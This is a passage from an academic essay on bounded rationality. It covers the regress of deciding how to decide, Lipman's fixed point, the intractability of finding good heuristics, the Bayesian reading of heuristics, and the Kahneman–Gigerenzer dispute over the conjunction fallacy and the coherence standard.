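An economist could repair the syllogism by including the time and effort of thinking in the model, but deciding how much to think also takes time. Suppose someone choosing a mortgage could compare every offer in a weekend or five offers in an hour. Deciding which comparison is worth the time is a second problem, and deciding whether to spend time on that problem is a third.

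The economist Sidney Winter raised this objection in 1964, in a passage that Callebaut quotes. He wrote that treating satisficing as optimal search would only "push the crucial problem back a stage". The decision maker would still have to recognize what type of search the problem required, learn the relevant probabilities, and find the right procedure, all with the same limited resources.

The regress would be harmless if less were at stake at each successive stage. Suppose choosing the wrong mortgage could cost $1,000, using the wrong method to compare mortgages $100, and using the wrong way of choosing between those methods $10. If each round of thought costs $20, the third round would cost more than it could save, so the person can stop before it. Callebaut objects that no advocate of optimization has shown that the cost of errors shrinks in this way. Following the philosopher Jon Elster,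 he argues that without such a proof people must at some point make an unsupported choice, and they might as well make it close to the action itself.

### Savage's digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, and the definition of π determines every digit. To comply fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

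Counting the cost of computing does not clearly solve the problem, because the calculation can itself violate the axioms of probability. Suppose naming the right digit wins $10. Without any computation, the ten possible digits look equally likely, so a guess is worth $1 on average. Knowing the digit is worth $10, so computing it is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. But this calculation assigns a probability of one tenth to each digit, while the axioms require a probability of 0 for nine of them because they are logically impossible.

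Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes without creating a paradox. He suspected not, but could not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it, so the person can consistently be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. Other statisticians keep the full standard and measure how far someone's probabilities depart from it. Good's device makes the $1 valuation consistent, but it doesn't help a person who has no idea how long the computation would take, or which method to use, and who would have to think about that first.

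### Lipman's fixed point

The economist Barton Lipman proposed a way to include such a person in an optimizing model. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), agents treat logically impossible states of the world as possible until they discover, by thinking, which ones to rule out.

In one of his examples, the first option pays $100. The second pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Instead of choosing right away, the agent can try to test the number. It may not know whether its calculator can run the test, so it could also buy a book of algorithms. Each way of reducing uncertainty is a new option, about which the agent may again be uncertain.

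Let A be the original set of actions. For any set of options O, let Φ(O) be the set the agent has once it can also try to resolve its uncertainty about the options in O. The regress is then the sequence

A, Φ(A), Φ(Φ(A)), …

The regress ends if there is a set O* for which O* = Φ(O*), so that every way of thinking about the options in the set is already one of the options. Such a set is a fixed point of Φ, and Lipman proved that one exists. The finite steps may never reach it, but a long enough transfinite sequence, which continues after all the finite steps, always does.

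The theorist, not the agent, works through this sequence to build a complete model of what the agent thinks it can do. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes whatever option seems best to it. He sees no alternative, because the only reason he can find for someone to consider one action best and choose another is pure whim, which nobody can predict.

The theorem answers the charge that it is inconsistent to assume that a limited agent chooses its way of deciding optimally, but it relies on a very weak notion of optimality. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate", so someone who takes the $100 because they wrongly believe that every 500-digit number ending in 7 is prime counts as an optimizer. The assumption of optimality makes no predictions until someone specifies how the agent sees its situation, which Lipman calls the key to modelling limited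 rationality. Lipman (1999) later showed that agents who miss some implications of what they know can still have preferences that fit an expected-utility formula. His proof needs only very weak conditions, so many agents fit the formula and learning that a particular agent does reveals little.

The fixed point also doesn't explain why it is reasonable to stop thinking. In everyday life people stop after a step or two, and Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* identifies the philosophical problem as explaining what would make stopping rational. Lipman's agent stops because stopping seems best to it, but that judgment may be wrong.

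### Leaving the optimum to evolution or a designer

The regress arises because the agent has to optimize its own thinking. Advocates of bounded optimality avoid this by letting a designer choose the agent's program. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution has already found good procedures for most human decisions. An agent can run a program without comparing it with others, just as a rat can follow the rule of eating what other rats have eaten. This is the best reply to the regress as a problem for the agent, but it assumes that evolution or a designer can find the program.

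Rich and colleagues tested this assumption mathematically in 2020. They described an environment by its possible situations, the way an organism represents them, the available actions, and the value of each action in each situation. Evolution must find a mind whose actions have at least a certain average value and that keeps the resources it needs to run within a limit. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational minds and for minds that use simple heuristics. The problem remains NP-hard in general even if the required value is below the maximum.

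They also found that a classical maximizer is surprisingly easy to produce, since a short program can check every possibility and choose the best. But a creature running that program would take impossibly long to make many of its decisions. The difficult computation has to happen either during evolution or when the individual decides.

These results concern the hardest environments, and evolution may have faced easier ones. Natural selection also only has to produce a mind that does better than its competitors, not the best possible one. But if that is all it produced, researchers cannot assume that the mind's procedures are optimal. Callebaut reports that results from studies of animal foraging contradict the quantitative predictions of optimal models more often than they support them. Adding another factor to the model can often restore the fit. A designer faces the same general problem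 but can choose a manageable case, as Russell and Subramanian did with their mail sorter.

### The "as if" defence

Milton Friedman's defence of economic theory would make the regress irrelevant. In a 1953 essay, he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples was an expert billiards player. Equations from physics can predict the player's shots, although the player doesn't solve them. In the same way, people may act as if they had found the best option, however they actually choose.

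Simon replied in 1963 that this principle was meant to save classical theory, because people plainly cannot find the maximum. *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* (2016) quotes him as calling unrealistic premises "not a virtue in scientific theory but a necessary evil". Scientists have to simplify because their own computing capacity is limited, as Simon himself did when he assumed quadratic costs for a factory. But simplifying a model for the scientist's convenience does not make the people in it any better at computing.

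A prediction's success may also not depend on the assumption that people maximize. A shopper who spends $20 a month on coffee out of habit will buy ten bags when the price is $2 and five when it is $4. An economist can choose a utility function that yields these purchases, but the habit and the price explain them just as well. Callebaut summarizes a similar complaint from Simon's later writings. Simon thought that economists' predictions depended mostly on untested assumptions about the circumstances of choice, and that with the same assumptions, one could usually reach the same conclusions by supposing only that people were procedurally rational.

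Friedman's "as if" defence is weakest when finding the maximum is intractable. Bossaerts and colleagues objected that anyone whose choices always match the solution to a problem must have solved it. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, examined five interpretations of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem of intractability. They still accept "as if" explanations of behaviour that is tractable to compute.

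### Simon's broader criterion

Simon conceded part of the optimizers' case in 1955. He wrote that to find out whether one procedure is more rational than another, we usually have to construct "a broader criterion of rationality" that covers both as approximations. For the house sellers, net proceeds are such a criterion. The optimal acceptance price is better than gradual adjustment by this criterion, but calculating net proceeds in advance requires the distribution of offers, which the adjusting seller doesn't have.

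The concession lets theorists use optimization to evaluate a procedure without claiming that the agent optimizes. It also requires less than optimization under constraints does, because a theorist can rank two procedures without knowing the best possible one. Simon wanted theorists to say whether they were describing the agent's own procedure or judging it from a higher level.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon went further and described optimizing as one way of satisficing. Decision makers can look for a satisfactory solution to a realistic problem, or they can find the exact optimum of a simplified problem and accept that as good enough. His factory rule was an example of the second approach. Callebaut points out that this reverses the economists' claim. Either side can describe the other's procedures as a special case of its own, so the possibility of such a description doesn't show which side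 is right.

### Heuristics as extreme cases of Bayesian inference

A more technical way to absorb the ecological reading is to treat its heuristics as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts with prior beliefs and revises them using data. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as certain Bayesian models when the prior beliefs become infinitely strong.

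For tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, the reasoner knows which way each cue points and has to estimate its weight. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a width set by η. When η is large, the data largely determine the weights, making the method close to ordinary regression. As η shrinks, the reasoner becomes more certain that all the weights are tiny, and the data have less influence. Each estimated weight approaches the average of the half-curve, which is √(2/π) × η, or about 0.8η.

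If η is small enough for the data to make almost no difference, say 0.01, every weight is about 0.008. When three cues favour one city and two favour the other, the totals are 0.024 and 0.016, so the reasoner picks the first city. Since only the comparison matters, adding equal weights amounts to counting cues.

Take-the-best requires a different model, in which the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, so in the limit each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. The model then follows the cue with the largest weight among those that distinguish the options. Parpart and colleagues added this decision rule separately, because it does not follow from the prior. Under a rule that gives every cue one vote, the same weights produce tallying. The derivation therefore shows how a strong prior can lead someone to ignore the overlap between cues, but not why they would decide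 using only one cue.

Parpart and colleagues also tested models with priors of intermediate strength on the 20 data sets from Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest. An intermediate model predicted best on every one. On the house price data, take-the-best beat regression with 20 cases to learn from but lost to it with 100. They conclude that it is never optimal to discard relevant information if the reasoner can combine it with the right prior and computing power is unlimited.

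This is good evidence against Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim, that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. It is weaker evidence against the ecological reading as a whole, because the best strength for the prior depends on the environment, and a person would have to find it somehow. Parpart and colleagues also attribute the success of heuristics to strong priors that approximate the structure of the environment, which is a version of the ecological explanation.

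The derivation shows that two methods give the same answers, as adding 7 five times gives the same answer as multiplying 7 by 5. It does not show that people who count cues are Bayesians. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics because the better models are intractable, or uses one of the better models, in which case heuristics fit the behaviour only because their answers are similar.

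Experimenters could try to distinguish tallying from Bayesian inference with a very strong but finite prior. Someone who tallies has to guess when two cities tie, as Hamburg and Cologne do. The Bayesian would weight the cues slightly unequally and could use the difference to break the tie. With enough further data, the Bayesian would come to trust some cues much more than others, while someone who tallied would go on counting them equally. But a person might stop tallying and adopt another heuristic, so a gradual change in the weights would be better evidence for the Bayesian model than a sudden one.

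### The problem of finding the right heuristics

Advocates of the ecological reading often object that optimization is intractable. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) applied the same tractability test to heuristics, which Gigerenzer's group collectively call a person's adaptive toolbox. The toolbox is easy to use, but someone or something has to assemble it.

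In their model, each heuristic is a short list of cues with an action attached to each. The person takes the action attached to the first cue on the list that applies, or a default action if none does. Another list of the same kind selects which heuristic to use. A toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action. The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required share. With ten possible events to use as cues and ten actions, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes.

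Some enormous sets are easy to search, so the number alone doesn't prove that this search is hard. The proof relates the problem to one already known to be NP-hard. Suppose a county can afford five fire stations, and every town must either have one or border a town that does. To turn this into a problem about heuristics, let each town stand for a situation and also for an event that occurs in its own situation and those of its neighbours. In all these situations, the right choice is to act. In one further situation, no event occurs and the right choice is to wait. A heuristic that checks five events, and acts if any of them occurs, is right everywhere only if the five corresponding towns are suitable places for the stations. Anyone with a fast general method for finding good heuristics could therefore solve the fire-station problem quickly.

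Rich and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed required share above zero. It stays hard when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, when the toolbox contains only one heuristic, and when a single event, situation or action changes in an environment that already has a good toolbox. Adapting gradually to a slowly changing world is therefore not necessarily easy. As before, these results assume that P ≠ NP. Under a further assumption that computer scientists widely accept, random variation doesn't avoid the problem either.

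Some of the results are less threatening than they seem. If every situation has at least one satisfactory action among the same ten, some single action must be satisfactory in at least a tenth of the situations, so a person could reach that success rate by always doing the same thing. A low required success rate is hard to reach only where there are many actions or where some situations have no satisfactory action. If one of 1,000 situations changes, the old toolbox's success rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Restoring the required rate may be intractable, but it becomes urgent only after many such changes.

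The proofs also cover every environment the model allows, including ones that no creature has lived in. Rich and colleagues accept this and reply that advocates of heuristics should state which features of real environments make the search easier. They reject the suggestion that humans were simply lucky. Luck could produce a good toolbox once, just as a fair coin could land tails 100 times in a row, but it would explain neither well, and people would need to be lucky again whenever the environment changed. The results are compatible with people having good heuristics, but they remove the ecological reading's supposed advantage in tractability, since its advocates, like the resource-rational theorists, have yet to explain how people acquired their procedures.

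### Where the readings still disagree

Some of the dispute is only about how to describe behaviour. When nobody knows a house seller's search costs, an economist can call an acceptance price of $21,000 either a satisficer's aspiration level or the optimal price at a search cost of $800 per offer. Similarly, someone who counts cues can be described as a Bayesian with an extreme prior if the only evidence is a set of answers that both methods would produce.

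The descriptions predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the cost of an offer really is $800 and then doubles, an optimizer should immediately lower the acceptance price to about $19,340. A seller who adjusts the price only after disappointing offers will keep it at $21,000 at first. Caplin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, with mixed results. The students responded to effort as an optimizer should, but not to the number of options.

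Researchers also have a factual disagreement about what people could gain from using more information. Parpart and colleagues' results imply that a person with a suitable prior would do better to use every cue, while Gigerenzer's group doubt that people can improve on simple rules in an uncertain world. Who is right depends on whether people can learn the right prior from the amount of experience they have, which the contests between statistical methods do not test.

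Measuring the time and effort that decisions take and observing how people think could settle these questions, but not whether a rational person must use the best available procedure. Suppose the adjusting house seller could have earned another $380 with a procedure that was no harder to learn or use. The seller fell short by the resource-rational standard but behaved rationally by Simon's 1955 standard, because the procedure the seller used was within their powers and produced a satisfactory sale.

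## Which standard a bounded agent should be measured by

Simon's 1955 standard and the resource-rational one both allow for an agent's limits, but psychologists who study judgment have mostly used a standard that does not. They compare people's answers with the rules of logic, probability and expected utility, and use the differences to learn how the mind works. This is the error reading of bounded rationality. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* quotes an early statement of it by the economist Richard Thaler, who wrote in 1980 that people depart from normative models in predictable ways because of what Simon called bounded rationality. Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, reviewed his work with Tversky under the subtitle "Mapping Bounded Rationality".

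### Errors as evidence about the mind

Kahneman and Tversky modelled their method on the study of vision. A mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, which shows that people use haze to judge distance. Haze is usually a good guide, so the error reveals a process that normally works. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) describes judgmental heuristics in the same way, as often useful but sometimes misleading. With the representativeness heuristic, people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype, and with the availability heuristic, by how easily examples come to mind.

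The comparison with vision is imperfect, because the distance to a mountain can be measured, whereas people with different knowledge can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) acknowledged this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Outside games of chance and random samples, probability theory mainly requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. The simplest requirement is the conjunction rule: A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because A is true whenever both are.

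To test this rule, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second answer, which breaks the rule. Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways of making the rule easier to see.

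| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
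| Rate the original statements | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Expertise in the subject did not help. When internists ranked a patient's likely symptoms, they broke the rule in 91 per cent of cases on average.

In another test, students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can appear only if the shorter one does, though it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer one. It has about an 8.1 per cent chance of appearing, compared with about 12.5 per cent for the shorter one, so choosing it lowered a student's expected winnings by about $1.10.

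### Gigerenzer's objection and the reply

Gigerenzer (1991) objected to the standard and thought it "foolish" to call the answers fallacies, because many statisticians define probability as how often something happens in the long run. On that definition, a single person like Linda has no probability of being a bank teller. He also pointed out that "probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible". Gigerenzer (2001) complained that researchers impose "content-blind norms" without first analysing the problem. He recommended asking how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. When Klaus Fiedler did so in 1988, few people broke the rule.

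Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism". They argued that someone who gives a 99 per cent probability both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake, even if the event can happen only once. They added that the conjunction rule doesn't require exact numbers, since anyone can see that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* finds his view less extreme than they made it sound. Gigerenzer accepts that there may be norms for single cases, but complains that researchers have assumed what those norms are without argument.

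The ambiguity of "probable" is a reasonable objection to the Linda problem, but it doesn't apply to the dice game, which involves frequencies and never mentions probability. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) accepts the rules of logical rationality in what Savage called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible state and consequence. The dice game is a small world, so the students who chose the longer sequence were wrong by his standard too.

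Kahneman and Tversky also explained the effect of frequencies differently, having reported it themselves in 1983. They had asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, but only 25 per cent did so when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting makes it easier to picture one group inside another. If so, frequencies should not help people who see only one of the questions. To test this, they asked one group how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The median answer was "13–20" in the first group and "more than 50" in the second.

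Nobody in these two groups contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. This is a fair answer if the aim is to find out how people judge, but it doesn't show that any particular person made an error.

### Where the replications stand

In 2001, Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study in which Mellers arbitrated between the other two. Hertwig suspected that people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus the feminists. If so, the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" should remove the conjunction effect. Their three experiments gave mixed results, so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate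 conjunction bias*. Each person estimated the size of one group among 100 people like Linda and one among 100 people like James, a college dropout from a bohemian family.

| Group | Linda: bank tellers and feminists | James: Republicans and artists |
|---|---|---|
| Likely group alone (feminists or artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely group alone (bank tellers or Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
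| Both, worded with "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

The effect appeared for Linda, even with frequencies, but not for James, and the wording made no detectable difference to either. Gigerenzer's 2024 claim that frequencies make the fallacy "largely disappear" therefore holds for people who compare the two groups directly, but not for those who judge them separately. According to *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, fewer people commit the fallacy when given a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they can discuss the problem, especially in groups of three.

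### Descriptive, prescriptive and normative questions

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop named the dispute the "rationality wars" in 2002. They thought the two sides mainly disagreed about how often people reason well, with one side emphasizing the failures and the other the successes. Gigerenzer, who describes himself as "a contestant, not an observer", replies that the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning. Both accounts are partly right, because the dispute mixes descriptive questions about how people judge, prescriptive questions about how to help them judge better, and the normative question of which standard to measure them by.

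Much of the descriptive dispute is a matter of emphasis. In one experiment, people read a personality sketch and judged whether it described an engineer or a lawyer. They knew how many of each were in the group, but gave this information too little weight. Gigerenzer reports that this error largely disappeared when people drew the sketches from an urn themselves. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the answers in his study still missed the correct ones by 6.6 to 15.5 per cent, which is compatible with his report.

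The two sides also accept the same findings on overconfidence. In a study by Ruth May, students answered 72 per cent of questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81 per cent, but they estimated that they had got only 63 per cent right. Kahneman and Tversky write that their disagreement with Gigerenzer here is "normative, not descriptive". They think a person's confidence should match their accuracy, and Gigerenzer seemed to them unwilling to apply a standard to confidence.

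The prescriptive dispute is more practical. Suppose a DNA test wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. In a city of 100,000, about ten innocent people would match, along with the true source, so without other evidence a man who matches has only a one in eleven chance of being the source. A juror may instead conclude that he is almost certainly the source. In an experiment with two realistic rape cases, 13 per cent of legal professionals worked out such a probability correctly when given percentages, and 68 per cent did so when given counts of people. With counts, 32 per cent found the defendant guilty, compared with 45 per cent with percentages.

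Gigerenzer's remedy is to teach people to use counts. He opposes "nudging", in which governments steer choices by changing how they present options, and cites a reanalysis of 212 studies that found no benefit after correcting for unpublished failures. But one can accept his remedy without accepting his view of rationality. The experiment with lawyers used Bayes' rule to decide which answers were correct, so it supports the remedy equally well even if Kahneman and Tversky are right about the standard.

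Separating the questions leaves one real disagreement, which is whether breaking a rule of logic or probability is enough to make a judgment irrational.

### Coherence and success

An agent is rational by the coherence standard if its beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. The success standard instead measures how accurate the agent's judgments are, or how well it reaches its goals. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) recounts the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that verdicts on people's competence depend on which standard a researcher adopts.

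A person can do well on coherence and badly on accuracy, or the reverse. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), give the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent. A similar view in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 100 per cent, but is far closer to the truth.

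Kahneman and Tversky did not treat coherence as sufficient, and wrote in 1974 that "internal consistency is not enough" for probabilities to be rational (quoted in Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016). Many of the biases they described are also errors by the success standard, because Kahneman and Tversky compared people's estimates of quantities and frequencies with measured values.

The success standard also has difficulties. A drunk driver who gets home safely has succeeded only by luck, so we have to judge a procedure over many cases and decide which cases count, as with the tests of take-the-best. We also need to know the agent's goal. Coherence seems to avoid these problems, since we can check it without knowing anything about the world.

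Coherence and accuracy are also connected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 50 per cent chance of no rain. If we measure error by squared distance from the truth, the total error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent would have lower errors in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James M. Joyce proved a general result of this kind in 1998: for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. But a coherent forecaster can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. Someone who said 10 and 90 per cent would have an error of 1.62 if it rained.

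### Money pumps and Dutch books

The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent people can end up losing money whatever happens. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay ten cents to exchange any fruit for one they prefer. They start with an apple, pay to exchange it for a cherry, pay again to exchange the cherry for a banana, and pay a third time to get the apple back. They are now 30 cents poorer with the same fruit, and the cycle can repeat. Economists call such a person a money pump.

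A Dutch book does the same with probabilities. Suppose a student gives a 10 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 20 per cent chance that she is a feminist bank teller, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. A bookmaker sells the student a $20 ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. The student sells the bookmaker a $10 ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a bank teller. The student is now $10 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payments cancel. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the student owes another $100. The student therefore loses at least $10 in every case. Nobody can construct such a set of bets against a person whose odds obey the rules of probability.

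Both arguments assume that people will trade at their stated values, on either side of a bet, and keep doing so without noticing a pattern. But people can refuse. Defenders of coherence can answer that the loss is only a symptom of valuing the same thing in two incompatible ways. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the incompatibility harms people who are never offered such bets or trades.

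### Whether incoherence costs people anything

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of such harm. Their keyword search on money pumps found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone repeatedly losing money because their preferences were circular. These were only the articles that matched the search terms, though Gigerenzer describes them in his retrospective as over 100 studies that reported circular preferences.

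Many people would rather play a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 than one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, yet they put a higher price on the second. This is called a preference reversal. Suppose someone prefers the first bet but values it at $3 and the second at $5. A trader could sell them the second bet for $5, exchange it for the first, and buy that back for $3. The person would end up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

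Only four of 1,036 articles tested whether preference reversals cost people anything. In one study, reversals initially made up a third of choices. The rate halved after three rounds in which traders exploited the reversals, and was below 5 per cent after nine. In a second study, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In a third study, reversals remained as common as before, but the average loss from each fell by 39 per cent.

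Arkes and colleagues conclude that incoherence rarely harms people, or that they learn to avoid it when it does. The four studies support the second claim better than the first, because in them the trap works until people learn to be more coherent. As for the other articles, Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none, and researchers have hardly looked. When Arkes and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 specialists for examples, they received ten studies and thought only one came close to being one, an experiment in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule. They put Tversky and Kahneman's dice game in the same category, but object that nobody tested whether the players would have learned.

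Two other studies compare coherence with success. Berg and colleagues asked 125 academics, mostly economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their beliefs had no correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In a study of more than 800 people by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, those whose choices violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those whose choices did not. These results make coherence a poor measure of how well someone is doing. However, a person with accurate beliefs might still gain by removing the remaining contradictions, and Joyce's result implies that there is always some accuracy to gain.

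Some apparent incoherence comes from describing the options too simply. In an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing. The inconsistency disappears if we count "the last apple" and "an apple when others remain" as different options. But if we may always redescribe the options like this, no choice is ever inconsistent. Testing someone's coherence therefore requires some knowledge of what they care about as well as logic, as Arkes and colleagues argue.

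### Whether limits change what an agent ought to do

Suppose that coherence is always worth having but beyond human powers. We could say that people ought to be coherent and have a good excuse for failing, or that they have no such obligation. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends a position of the second kind, which draws on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

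1. If people ought to reason in a certain way, they are able to.
2. Nobody is able to keep all their beliefs coherent.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that people ought to keep all their beliefs coherent.

Arkes and colleagues support the second premise with a calculation. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs, which they say would take over six years of eight-hour days at one second per pair. It would take about 156 such days, and the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of beliefs, so the task is tractable by the usual definition. The better argument is that beliefs can be consistent in pairs but not together, as with "Ann or Ben is at home", "Ann is out" and "Ben is out". Checking large sets of such beliefs for joint consistency is NP-hard.

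The argument therefore removes the duty to be fully coherent, but not the duty to avoid contradictions that one could easily find. Checking the two statements about Linda takes only a few seconds. The argument also doesn't cover reasoning that is possible but takes too much time or effort, such as checking all 1,024 sets in a ten-item knapsack problem. For these cases, Thorstad argues that the effort required can make a possible option irrational, just as it might be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train.

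Critics can attack the first premise. A man who has lost all his money still owes his debts, so he seems to have an obligation he can't meet. One reply is that he owes the money but isn't required to pay it today. Another criticism is that "ought" sometimes expresses an evaluation, without requiring anything of anyone. A chess position may have a best move that no human could find, and an ideal theory of rationality might describe the best beliefs in the same sense.

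Thorstad distinguishes a weak reading, on which bounded and ideal rationality are different and compatible types of assessment, from a strong reading, which he favours. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and it takes cognitive limits into account. He argues by analogy with physical action that, since we don't say a person would ideally lift a five-ton boulder by hand, we shouldn't invent a separate rationality for minds without limits. But chess players find it useful to know the best move even when it was beyond them, and they don't call a player irrational for missing it. This favours the weak reading, on which we can measure how good a belief is against an unreachable ideal without judging whether the person reasoned badly.

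### Which limits count

If an agent's limits affect what is rational for it, we need to know which limits count. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that defenders of bounded rationality make allowances for a small memory or slow processing, but not for delusional reasoning or a habit of overestimating the moral superiority of one's own side. She sees no principled way to distinguish the limits they allow for from those they don't.

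Thorstad proposes to hold fixed only an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of the mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but the beliefs it holds at the moment are not. Unreliable heuristics don't count as limits either, because the same architecture could run better ones. His proposal gives a plausible result for the Linda problem. Most of the graduate students with statistical training obeyed the rule in the rating task, so human architecture evidently allows the right answer.

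The proposal allows for fewer limits than "ought implies can" would. Someone who has never studied probability can't learn Bayes' rule in the moment before answering, any more than they can enlarge their memory. If inability is what matters, their ignorance should count as a limit too. Thorstad could reply that they ought to have learned the rule earlier, but that would be a criticism of a different decision, and not everyone had the chance to learn it.

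### Approximating an ideal

An ideal might still be worth approaching even if nobody can reach it. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that limited agents should be as coherent as they can. In the Dutch book above, the student's two probabilities conflict by ten percentage points, so the guaranteed loss is $10. If they conflicted by only two points, the loss would be $2.

But partial progress towards an ideal is not always an improvement. The house seller who kept to a price calculated from outdated figures never sold, despite being closer to the ideal procedure than the seller who adjusted the price gradually.

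The philosopher Robert Pasnau starts from a more modest ideal, the most perfect state that beings like us could reach in a world like ours, and then asks how much of it we can reasonably expect of people in ordinary life. Thorstad would instead start with a standard, such as accuracy, for judging particular beliefs or ways of reasoning, and ask which of the agent's available procedures does best by that standard. This avoids the seller's problem because it compares procedures by their results rather than their resemblance to an ideal. But it requires theorists to agree on the standard, and Thorstad leaves open the choice between accuracy, coherence and other values.

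Thorstad's approach also changes how we judge errors. He proposes that many violations of the traditional rules come from people reasoning as well as their limits allow, as in the resource-rational explanation of anchoring. On an interpretation he attributes to Simon, a belief is rational if it results from a rational process, so a biased estimate can be rational. On the interpretation Thorstad adopts, we judge the process and the belief separately, so the estimate may be irrational even if the person could have avoided it only by wasting effort. Either way, the defence depends on how much effort it would have taken to avoid the error. If someone knows that they usually adjust too little from their first guess, and could adjust further with almost no extra effort but doesn't, their limits no longer explain the mistake.

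## How the readings judge the same agents

Whether an agent has an excuse for a poor decision depends on what else it could have done, and theorists disagree about which alternatives count. Their disagreements are easier to see when the readings are applied to the same people: a house seller, a doctor, two weather forecasters, an employer and someone with a notebook. Verdicts not attributed to a named author are inferred from the premises of each reading. Cognitivism and situated action are theories of how people think and set no standard of rationality, so they matter only in the notebook case, where they affect who or what counts as the agent.

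### A seller with a fixed price

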